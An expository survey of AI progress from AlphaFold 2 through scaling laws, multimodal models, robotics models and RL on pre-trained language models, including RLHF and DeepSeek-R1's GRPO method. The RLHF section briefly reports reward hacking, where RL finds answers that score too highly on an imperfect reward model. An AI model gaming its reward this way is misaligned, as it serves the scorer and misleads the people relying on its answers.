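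$$\text{loss}=\underset{k,\,i}{\text{mean}}\;\min\!\big(c,\;\lVert T_k^{-1}x_i-\hat T_k^{-1}\hat x_i\rVert\big)$$

$T_k$ is the position and orientation of amino acid $k$, $x_i$ is the position of atom $i$, and the hats mark the real structure. $T_k^{-1}x_i$ is the position of atom $i$ measured from amino acid $k$. The cap $c$ stops a badly misplaced region from dominating the result. Measuring positions this way also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which comparing distances could not do because the distances in both are identical.

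Other losses train the network on related tasks. In one task, the network fills in hidden entries in the table of related sequences, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words.

Jumper and colleagues also trained AlphaFold on proteins with unknown structures. They used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the predictions with the highest confidence. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from known structures. To keep the new network from just reproducing the first network's predictions, they gave it less information, for instance only some of the related sequences. This procedure, called self-distillation, improved accuracy considerably.

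Training took about a week and a half on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, which DeepMind said were roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors. DeepMind called this modest by the standards of large models in 2020, and it was far less hardware than the 5,000 TPUs that had generated AlphaZero's practice games.

### The 2020 results

AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT score of 92.4 at CASP in 2020, and 87.0 in the free modelling category. Jumper and colleagues also report the errors in ångströms, leaving out the worst 5% of each prediction. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares AlphaFold 2's average TM-scores with those of several other entries, the best of which came from David Baker's group.

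| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Average TM-score, all 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, 23 free-modelling targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |

AlphaFold 2's results were good enough to make the assessors suspicious. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, by a group that took part in the assessment, reports that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said DeepMind was either close to solving the problem or cheating. The group responded by entering a membrane protein of its own, whose structure was still unknown and so could not have been leaked. AlphaFold 2 scored around 80 on it, while the next best groups scored around 55. Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor, told DeepMind that his team had been stuck on a structure for almost a decade and could solve it with AlphaFold's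 models.

Because a contest with about 100 targets might overstate a method's accuracy, Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on structures that entered the archive after its training data ended. On 3,144 protein chains without a close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This was somewhat worse than at CASP, but the test used whole chains, in which a slight error at a joint between two sections can misplace everything beyond it.

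AlphaFold 2 also failed clearly on five CASP targets, scoring below 70 on each, by Bouatta and colleagues' count. Three were parts of larger complexes, and AlphaFold 2 had learned to predict proteins one at a time. Experimenters had determined the other two structures with nuclear magnetic resonance, which studies proteins in solution. These experimental structures may have been less accurate, or AlphaFold 2 may have learned to predict the shapes proteins take in crystals, since most structures in the archive come from crystals.

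Later systems have not improved much on AlphaFold 2 at this task. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, a 2025 report on the 2024 contest, found a small gain in accuracy on single proteins between 2020 and 2022 and almost none by 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out by then. This is probably because the best predictions already match experiments about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows.

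### Which parts mattered

Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold 2 one at a time, retrained the network and measured the change. They concluded that many different mechanisms contribute to its accuracy. In his blog post *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed the work and had built an earlier prediction system, notes with surprise that removing invariant point attention hardly mattered. It was the most elaborate piece of geometry in the system, and other researchers had expected it to be the key. Accuracy fell considerably only when recycling was removed as well. The two components apparently overlap in function, so an ablation that removes only one understates its value.

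The triangle updates show a similar overlap. A network with either kind could predict structures very accurately, and a network with both did better.

The related sequences are much harder to replace. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 of them, while having more than about 100 adds little. In another test, Jumper and colleagues removed two of its sequence databases, separately and together, without retraining the network. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 GDT points without one, 0.7 without the other, and 6.1 without both. Scores for most targets hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points, presumably because those proteins had few relatives in the remaining databases.

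### What the network learned about proteins

If AlphaFold 2 had learned the physics of folding, it should also work on proteins unlike any in nature. If it had mostly learned to infer a protein's shape from the traces evolution leaves, it should struggle where those traces are missing or misleading. The distinction matters for general intelligence because a system can learn a very good shortcut without working out how something behaves.

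Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each Evoformer block to see what shape the network had predicted at that stage. For one protein with many relatives, the shape was essentially complete within the first few layers. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein with only a few dozen known relatives, the predicted shape kept changing almost to the end but still reached a GDT score of 87. AlQuraishi speculates that the network infers the shape from evolutionary data when it can and otherwise relies on general physical knowledge.

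James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found more direct evidence in 2022. They gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and a candidate structure, but no related sequences, and used its confidence to rank the candidates by quality. The rankings were very accurate. They concluded that the network had learned an approximate energy function, a measure of how stable each shape would be. On their account, related sequences mainly help the network find the right region among the vast number of possible shapes, and it can then identify a good shape without them.

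Other tests showed the limits of that knowledge. Bouatta and colleagues had predicted that AlphaFold 2 might miss the effects of mutations, because it bases its answer on a whole family of proteins and one changed amino acid barely alters the family. In 2022, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters confirmed this for several mutations that experiments had shown to disrupt a protein's structure. AlphaFold 2 predicted nearly the normal shape for each of them.

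Some proteins switch between two stable folds. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 of these in 2022, and 94% of its predictions matched one fold but missed the other. This failure is weaker evidence about whether AlphaFold 2 learned physics than its failure on mutations, because it was never trained to predict two structures for one protein. Jumper and colleagues describe the network as producing the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. That also explains why it can predict the correct shape of a protein that folds only around a haem group, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin, even when its input contains no haem. A physical simulation without the haem should not give that shape.

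Successor models have a similar weakness. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and comparable systems, which also predict how small molecules attach to proteins. They replaced the amino acids in a binding pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removed most of the contacts that should hold the molecule in place. The models still tended to put the molecule in the pocket.

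These findings are consistent if the learned energy function is reliable only near natural proteins. Telling a good shape from a bad one for a natural sequence is a different task from recognizing that an unnatural sequence won't fold or bind, and the archive contains very few such failures to learn from.

### Which route AlphaFold belongs to

AlphaFold came from a laboratory famous for RL, and David Silver is a co-author of both papers, but Bouatta and colleagues point out that no published version that they knew of used RL. AlphaFold 2 learned from correct answers. It also used self-distillation, which looks a little like self-play because the network learns from its own output. But AlphaFold 2 only discarded its low-confidence predictions, whereas in AlphaGo Zero a search improved on the network's moves before the network learned from them.

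AlphaFold 2 draws no more on neuroscience than any other neural network does. It most closely resembles large language models, which also use attention and learn to fill in hidden entries in their input. However, it was trained on a narrower range of data, and it learned to fill in hidden entries alongside structure prediction rather than in a separate pre-training stage.

AlphaFold reversed the trend in DeepMind's game programs toward less built-in knowledge. AlphaZero had stopped using even the fact that a Go board looks the same after a rotation. AlphaFold 2 had triangles, rigid backbones and rotations in 3D space built into its design, because its developers could not generate millions of new structures to make up for missing knowledge. However, if the network could do without invariant point attention, as the ablations suggest, it may have needed less built-in geometry than its designers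 gave it.

AlphaFold 2 is therefore weak evidence for any of the three routes, and stronger evidence of how DeepMind works. AlQuraishi estimated that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to get as far, and he credited DeepMind's lead to new ideas and professional software engineering rather than brute computing power. Having a large team work for years on one problem with a trusted score is a good way to solve hard problems, but people did the part of the work that looks most like general intelligence.

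### Two readings of its significance

DeepMind presented AlphaFold as more than an advance in biology. In its 2020 announcement, the company said its founding hope of using AI to understand fundamental scientific problems was starting to come true. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a 2026 conversation with Hassabis, James Manyika of Google calls AlphaFold the "first proof point" for Hassabis's ambition to use AI across science.

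More specifically, Hassabis says in the same conversation that he looks for problems with a vast number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either enough data or a simulator that can produce more. A network can then learn which solutions are plausible, so the program needs to consider only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. AlphaGo did this for Go moves and AlphaFold for protein shapes, and he thinks many other problems fit this description.

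The other reading is that AlphaFold solved one problem extremely well. This fits DeepMind's classification, where Morris and colleagues list AlphaFold as "Superhuman Narrow AI", although they call their placements approximate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, also counts AlphaFold as superhuman at a single task, and contrasts single-task systems with a more recent trend towards general-purpose ones.

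Calling AlphaFold 2 superhuman needs some care, because no scientist predicts a protein's structure just by looking at its amino acid sequence. CASP allows a rough comparison, since some teams combine software with human judgement while others enter fully automatic servers. In 2020 the Baker group's human-assisted entry had an average TM-score of 0.74, and its server had 0.64. AlphaFold 2 scored 0.91, well above what experts with good software could manage.

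The two readings are compatible because they apply the word "general" to different things. The trained network is narrow, since it can't play Go or even predict what a protein does. Hassabis's claim is about a method that people can apply to many problems, and one success could not establish how widely that method works. By his own account, the roughly 150,000 structures available were "just about enough" to train the network. Bouatta and colleagues doubted that the approach would carry over easily to RNA, a related molecule, because far fewer RNA structures were known.

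Hassabis does not claim that AlphaFold was close to AGI. He says that asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that current systems can't yet do it as well as human experts. AlphaFold worked on a question that biologists had posed half a century earlier, and CASP had spent 26 years working out how to score the answers.

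## 2020–2023: Scaling up, then adding images and actions

AlphaFold 2 learned partly by filling in hidden entries in its table of related proteins. Large language models learn most of what they know from a similar task, predicting what comes next in a text. Between 2020 and 2023, this simple task produced models that could do a far wider range of tasks than any game-playing system. Researchers then trained the same kind of model on images and robot actions as well, hoping that each kind of data would improve performance on the others.

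### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may have 50,000 entries or more. Training reduces the loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\log p(s_l\mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})$$

where $s_l$ is the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69. If it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Nobody has to label the data, because the text supplies its own answers.

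Some tokens are very hard to predict without a particular skill, such as addition for the token after "17 + 26 =" or translation for the English words after a French sentence and "in English:". The web contains many examples of both, so a model can lower the same loss by learning either skill.

However, the loss is averaged over all tokens, so a skill that affects few of them lowers it only slightly. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and learning to add raises the probability of the right answer there from 0.1 to 1. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but the average loss falls by only 0.00023. Learning grammar and common phrases lowers the average much more, so a small model will mostly learn those. Rarer skills should appear once a model is large enough, and has trained for long enough, to have learned the more common patterns. This is a reason to try scaling up, but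 it doesn't guarantee that any particular skill will appear.

### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, data or computing power, as long as neither of the other two limited performance. For model size the exponent was about 0.076, so a model with ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) had a loss about 16% lower. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large. The gains were small relative to the increase in size, but they were predictable, so a laboratory could estimate how well a larger model would perform before paying to train it.

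In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The fitted values were $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

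Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter requires roughly two operations to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to compute the gradient. DeepMind tested its scaling formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens and comparing it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model.

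| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, $N$ | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, $D$ | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations, $6ND$ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Cost of limited size, $A/N^{\alpha}$ | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Cost of limited data, $B/D^{\beta}$ | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size trained with similar computing power, scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. Kaplan's team had recommended using most additional computing power to train larger models. Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, which made the supply of text a much more serious constraint.

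Both laws predict loss rather than ability. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive of how capabilities improve with computing power, at least over a limited range, but they note cases where simple laws break down. In The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift*, Oriol Vinyals, a technical lead of Google's Gemini models, compares scaling to tidying a room, where the first ten minutes make a huge difference but another ten minutes after seven hours make none.

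### GPT-3 and learning from examples

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, changed many researchers' minds. Earlier language models usually needed further training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often perform one from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent later did something similar in XLand, but its training had rewarded quick adaptation, whereas GPT-3 had only learned to predict text.

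In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, given examples in the prompt, scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, matching the best systems trained for it. GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem and about 80% of three-digit ones, while the next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Brown's team searched the training data for the three-digit addition problems in the test and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

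GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it got only about 25% of four-digit addition problems right. Still, it could translate, answer quiz questions and do some arithmetic with a single set of weights, a range of abilities that AlphaZero did not have.

Part of this breadth came from transfer between kinds of text. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimates how much each kind speeds up progress on particular tests. Mathematical text helped more on a programming test than any other kind, including code, while books slowed progress on all three tests. Experiments checked predictions based on these estimates in models with only 30 million and 150 million parameters, so they don't show whether the predictions hold for large models.

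### The Bitter Lesson and the cake

Two arguments from before GPT-3 now looked much stronger. One came from Richard Sutton, the co-inventor of TD learning, in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had all built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, but that more general methods then overtook those systems by using much more computing power. He expected two methods, search and learning, to keep improving with scale.

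GPT-3 fits this history well, since its designers built almost no linguistics into it. AlphaFold 2 fits less well, because more computing power alone could not have made up for the shortage of known protein structures. The lesson seems most reliable when data can grow along with computing power.

In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which prediction is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and RL is the cherry on top. He based the comparison on how much information each kind of learning provides, estimating that a reward supplies a few bits per trial and predicting video supplies millions.

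The gap is large for text too. The result of a chess game (win, draw or loss) carries at most 1.6 bits, however long the game was. At Chinchilla's predicted loss, each token still carries about 2.8 bits that the model failed to predict, so a page of 1,000 tokens supplies about 2,800 bits. The comparison somewhat understates the signal in RL, because AlphaZero also learned from its own search at every move. Many of the bits in a photograph also describe details of little use, such as the exact texture of a carpet. Still, LeCun's argument explains why a system that starts from nothing needs so much practice, and laboratories later adopted the order it implies, with pre-training first and RL afterwards.

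### Connecting images to text

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million images with captions from the web. It has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Contrastive training makes the lists for an image and its own caption similar, and pushes mismatched ones apart. For a batch of $n$ pairs, half of the loss is

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

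where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The other half does the same from captions to images. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a scaled similarity of 3 to its own caption, 1 to "a red car" and 0 to "a bowl of soup". The right caption gets a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^1+e^0)=0.84$, and the loss for that image is 0.17. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, so each image had to stand out from thousands of wrong captions.

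CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched a well-known network that had trained on all of them. But CLIP got only 88% on handwritten digits, which much simpler programs classify easily. OpenAI attributed this to the web data containing very few similar images, so CLIP's ability to classify many kinds of picture came largely from the variety of its data.

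CLIP can match text to pictures but can't write any. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) could, because it joined a vision network to Chinchilla. Both stayed frozen, and DeepMind trained new layers between them in which text draws information from the image by attention:

$$x\leftarrow x+\tanh(a)\cdot\text{Attention}(x,\text{image})$$

$x$ stands for the language model's internal numbers. The adjustable number $a$ starts at zero, so at first the image has no effect and the language model works as before. Training then changes $a$, and the image gradually begins to affect the output. With 32 examples in the prompt, Flamingo beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 image and video benchmarks. It could take images and video as input and still learn from examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 did. But because the language model was frozen, training on images could not improve it.

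### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to actions. Their network, Gato, had 1.2 billion parameters, which made it small enough to control a robot arm in real time. They converted all the data into one sequence, with words as tokens, images as square patches, button presses as whole numbers, and joint movements sorted into 1,024 numbered bins. Gato learned to predict the text and actions in this sequence. They cited Sutton's essay as a reason to expect one generic model to overtake specialised ones eventually.

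Gato learned by imitation rather than from reward. About 85% of its training mixture came from control tasks, mostly recordings of RL agents that had each mastered a single task. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, and it matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. Gato was clearly broader than DQN and MuZero, which needed a new network for each game, but this breadth reduced its performance somewhat. A network of the same size and design trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 games.

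Performing many tasks doesn't show that a model can apply what it has learned to new ones, so Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of pre-training. They then trained several versions of a smaller Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each task.

| Held-out task | Pre-training on everything | Pre-training on text and images only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | best result | no benefit |
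| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | best result, by a smaller margin | worse than no pre-training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | no better than pre-training on 3D-world tasks alone | helped |
| Boxing on the Atari | worse than no pre-training | worse than no pre-training |

These results are mixed. Control data helped with other control tasks, but captioned photographs helped only in the 3D world, whose images look fairly natural. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looked too different from everything else. The best case of transfer was on a real robot arm, though between two very similar tasks. Gato had seen robots stack red blocks on blue ones, and after 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green (plus some simulated ones), it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded 0.5% of the time.

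Gato could not learn a new task from its prompt, because a useful demonstration didn't fit in its 1,024-token memory. Nando de Freitas, one of its senior developers, nevertheless claimed that AI now needed only greater scale to reach general intelligence. Loukides (2022) disagreed in *Closer to AGI?*, and also reported LeCun's response that some fundamental concepts were still missing. The experiments gave de Freitas's claim some support, since larger versions of Gato did better on the same amount of data, but they didn't show that a larger Gato would transfer skills to a game like Boxing.

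### PaLM-E and RT-2

Google's robots gave better evidence of transfer in 2023, mostly because they started from much larger language models. PaLM-E added a vision network to PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. It converts camera images into lists of numbers like those PaLM uses to represent words, so a prompt can mix images and text. PaLM-E then writes a plan such as "go to the drawer, open it", and separate controllers carry out each step.

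Danny Driess and colleagues reported that PaLM-E planned much better after training on a mixture of web data and several robots' data than after training on one robot's data alone, with success rates more than doubling in some tests. After the mixed training, the smallest PaLM-E had lost about 87% of PaLM's performance at generating language, while the largest had lost about 4%.

RT-2, from July 2023, needed no separate controllers to move the robot. Google took models already trained on images and text from the web and trained them further to output robot movements as strings of numbers. With objects, backgrounds and rooms absent from the robot data, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. It could also pick up a toy dinosaur when asked for the "extinct animal", although no robot demonstration had taught it that phrase.

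Google also compared two 5-billion-parameter versions of RT-2 on the unfamiliar tests. One started from random weights and trained only on robot data, and it averaged 9%. The other began with web pre-training and kept some web data in the mixture, and it averaged 44%, so most of the success on these tests came from the web data. That data taught RT-2 what to pick up and where to put it, but the robot could still make only the kinds of movement in its demonstrations.

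### Competition, then synergy

RT-2 had added robot data to a finished model. In December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, which it had trained from the start on text, images, audio and video together. The largest version set records with 90% on MMLU and 59.4% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. But Google did not publish results for an otherwise identical model trained without images, so the scores can't show whether the joint training helped.

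Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, had made that comparison in more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including speech, images, code and molecules. They added an interaction term to Hoffmann's formula for a model that trains on two kinds of data, $i$ and $j$:

$$L(N,D_i,D_j)=\frac{L(N,D_i)+L(N,D_j)}{2}-C_{ij}+\frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}}+\frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

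The fraction at the start is the average loss of two separate models, one for each kind of data. $C_{ij}$ is the most that training on both kinds together can reduce the loss. The last two terms are the loss added by the two kinds competing for one network, and they shrink as the model and data grow. If $C_{ij}$ is 0.10 and the last two terms add up to 0.16, the joint model's loss is 0.06 higher than the average. If a larger model brings those terms down to 0.06, its loss is 0.04 lower than the average.

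For speech and text, the formula predicted a crossing point at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed as predicted. However, they tested only that one pair at full scale, and a lower prediction loss doesn't show which abilities improved. There was also odd behavior in the smaller runs, including one in which progress on speech stopped for about 15,000 steps before resuming.

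### What controlled studies found in 2025 and 2026

Most multimodal models were still language models with vision added after training, which made it hard to tell what the images contributed. A series of studies therefore trained models from scratch.

Adding images and video to training did little harm to models' language ability. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount of text plus an equal amount of video. The second predicted text at least as well. Adding captioned images made text prediction slightly worse, probably because captions are written differently from ordinary web pages. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that average scores on 16 text benchmarks held steady when they added images to a fixed amount of text. Because the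 images also took computing power to process, matching a text-only model's loss on text required 4.7% to 16.9% more computing power.

In multimodal training, the benefit is mainly from language to vision. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved every category of visual question and also improved image generation. Adding image-understanding data slightly lowered language scores, and adding image-generation data had little effect on other abilities. A further test used computer-drawn scenes and left one concept at a time out of part of the training. It showed that a network can learn a concept for one task and still be unable to use it for another. A model that had learned "yellow" only by answering questions about pictures could not draw yellow objects, although spatial relations, sizes and counts did carry over from answering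 to drawing, at least partly.

Training on general data also helps models answer visual questions. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 100 billion tokens of visual questions with models trained on 20 billion tokens of visual questions and 80 billion tokens of other data. The mixed models did better, whether the other data was text, captioned images or video without words.

The type of data can matter more than the amount. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and recordings of spoken ones. Among other things, the networks had to give the last digit of the sum of a seen digit and a heard one. If the image shows 7 and the recording says "five", the answer is 2, and neither input alone gives any clue. The networks learned this only from examples with both inputs, however much unpaired data they had. They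 did no better than chance until they had seen about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. If something similar holds for large models, silent video and separate text won't teach a model to combine sight and language without a good supply of paired examples.

It is less clear whether models need visual data from the start of training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that models with a longer text-only phase did worse on nearly all visual tests. But because the total budget was fixed at a trillion tokens, models that started vision later also saw less visual data, as few as 100 billion tokens instead of 500 billion. A fairer test kept the proportions the same and taught language, image understanding and image generation one after another. All six orders led to worse results on visual tasks than training on everything together, which may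 partly be because the models forgot what they had learned in earlier stages. Ma and Narayanan also describe a 2025 study by Mustafa Shukor and colleagues, who trained 457 image-text models and found that combining the data early helped small models but made little difference at larger scales.

Vision may also need far more data than language as models grow. Tong and colleagues estimate that the ideal ratio of visual to text data is 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with a billion, and 51 times as high for one with a trillion. Designs that activate only part of the network for each token reduce this gap.

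### Does language need perception?

Many researchers expected text-only models to reach a limit, because words get their meaning from things outside language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this argument in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on separate islands. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when one of the people is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it doesn't know what the words refer to. Tong and colleagues make a similar argument with Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. They say text describes the shadows and leaves out much of the world's physics and geometry.

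The strong form of this argument has done badly. GPT-3 learned a great deal from text without any images. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing among recent AI achievements, and it is hard to see how images would have helped with that, though RL after pre-training probably did. People who are blind from birth also learn a lot about colour from language alone.

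A weaker form of the argument is that perception adds something that is hard to learn from text, and there is now direct evidence for this. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, models trained on images did better at spatial puzzles written entirely in words, but they had also been trained on the captions, which might have explained the gain. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, ruled out that explanation by training pairs of models on identical text in the same order. One model in each pair was given the images, and the other was given blank padding in their place.

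Average scores on general language tests were almost the same with and without image training. On spatial reasoning from text alone, the largest model scored 44.25% when trained with images and 39.87% without. The steadiest gains were in finding objects, following routes and planning how to stack blocks. For example, success on stacking puzzles with five or more blocks rose from 13.0% to 16.6%. Images helped at five of the six model sizes, by varying amounts, but the researchers did not repeat the runs to see how much of the difference was due to chance.

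The models without images also improved, with their spatial score rising from 15.10% to 39.87% as they grew from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. That gain was more than five times as large as the one from adding images. At that scale, perception looks useful but not necessary for understanding text. It may matter more for skills that people rarely put into words, such as judging how hard to grip a wet glass, and written puzzles can't test those.

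Another, more practical reason to add images is that Chinchilla's formula requires ever more data, and high-quality text is running out. Vinyals pointed to video, even without words, as a huge source that nobody had yet fully used. A separate research programme developed around whether a model can learn how the world works just by watching it.

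## 2022–2026: Reinforcement learning on top of pre-trained models

A pre-trained language model predicts how a text continues, which isn't always what a user wants. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it might reply with four more quiz questions, because the web contains many lists of them. From 2022 onwards, AI laboratories dealt with this by adding a stage of RL after pre-training, which combined two of the three routes to general intelligence. Pre-training also made it easier for RL to find rewards. DQN pressed random buttons in Montezuma's Revenge and never found a reward, whereas a pre-trained model that attempts a maths problem will sometimes get it right.

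### RL from human feedback

OpenAI used RL from human feedback (RLHF) to train InstructGPT in 2022, and then ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. A common version assumes that

$$P(\text{a person prefers } A \text{ to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

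where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, predict that people will choose A 73% of the time. RL then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The reward model's scores only approximate what people like, so with enough training, RL tends to find answers that score too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking.

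### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often replace the reward model by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the code on test cases. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, learned through RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, but OpenAI published little about the method. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a detailed account of its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

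DeepSeek started from a 671-billion-parameter base model, which had been pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens but not trained further. For its first experiment, R1-Zero, it skipped supervised fine-tuning. It gave the model a short instruction to reason before answering. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

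The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs no value function. The usual alternative, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward at each point in an answer. That takes a lot of memory, and the estimate is hard to learn when the only reward comes after thousands of tokens. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

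$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433=1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$. Training then makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

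If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the question.

The full objective also keeps each update small:

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

$\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model produced it. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one round brings no extra benefit. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy.

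R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, its accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training. It increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either behavior directly.

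RL on checkable problems had made R1-Zero very good at mathematics, but it was poor at ordinary requests and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and a further stage of RL that included learned preference scores. The AIME score hardly changed, at 79.8%, but the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' replies to everyday requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

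### Does RL add ability?

R1-Zero may have learned new ways to reason, or RL may have made it more likely to use reasoning it had already learned in pre-training. DeepSeek's account somewhat supports the second explanation. The pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

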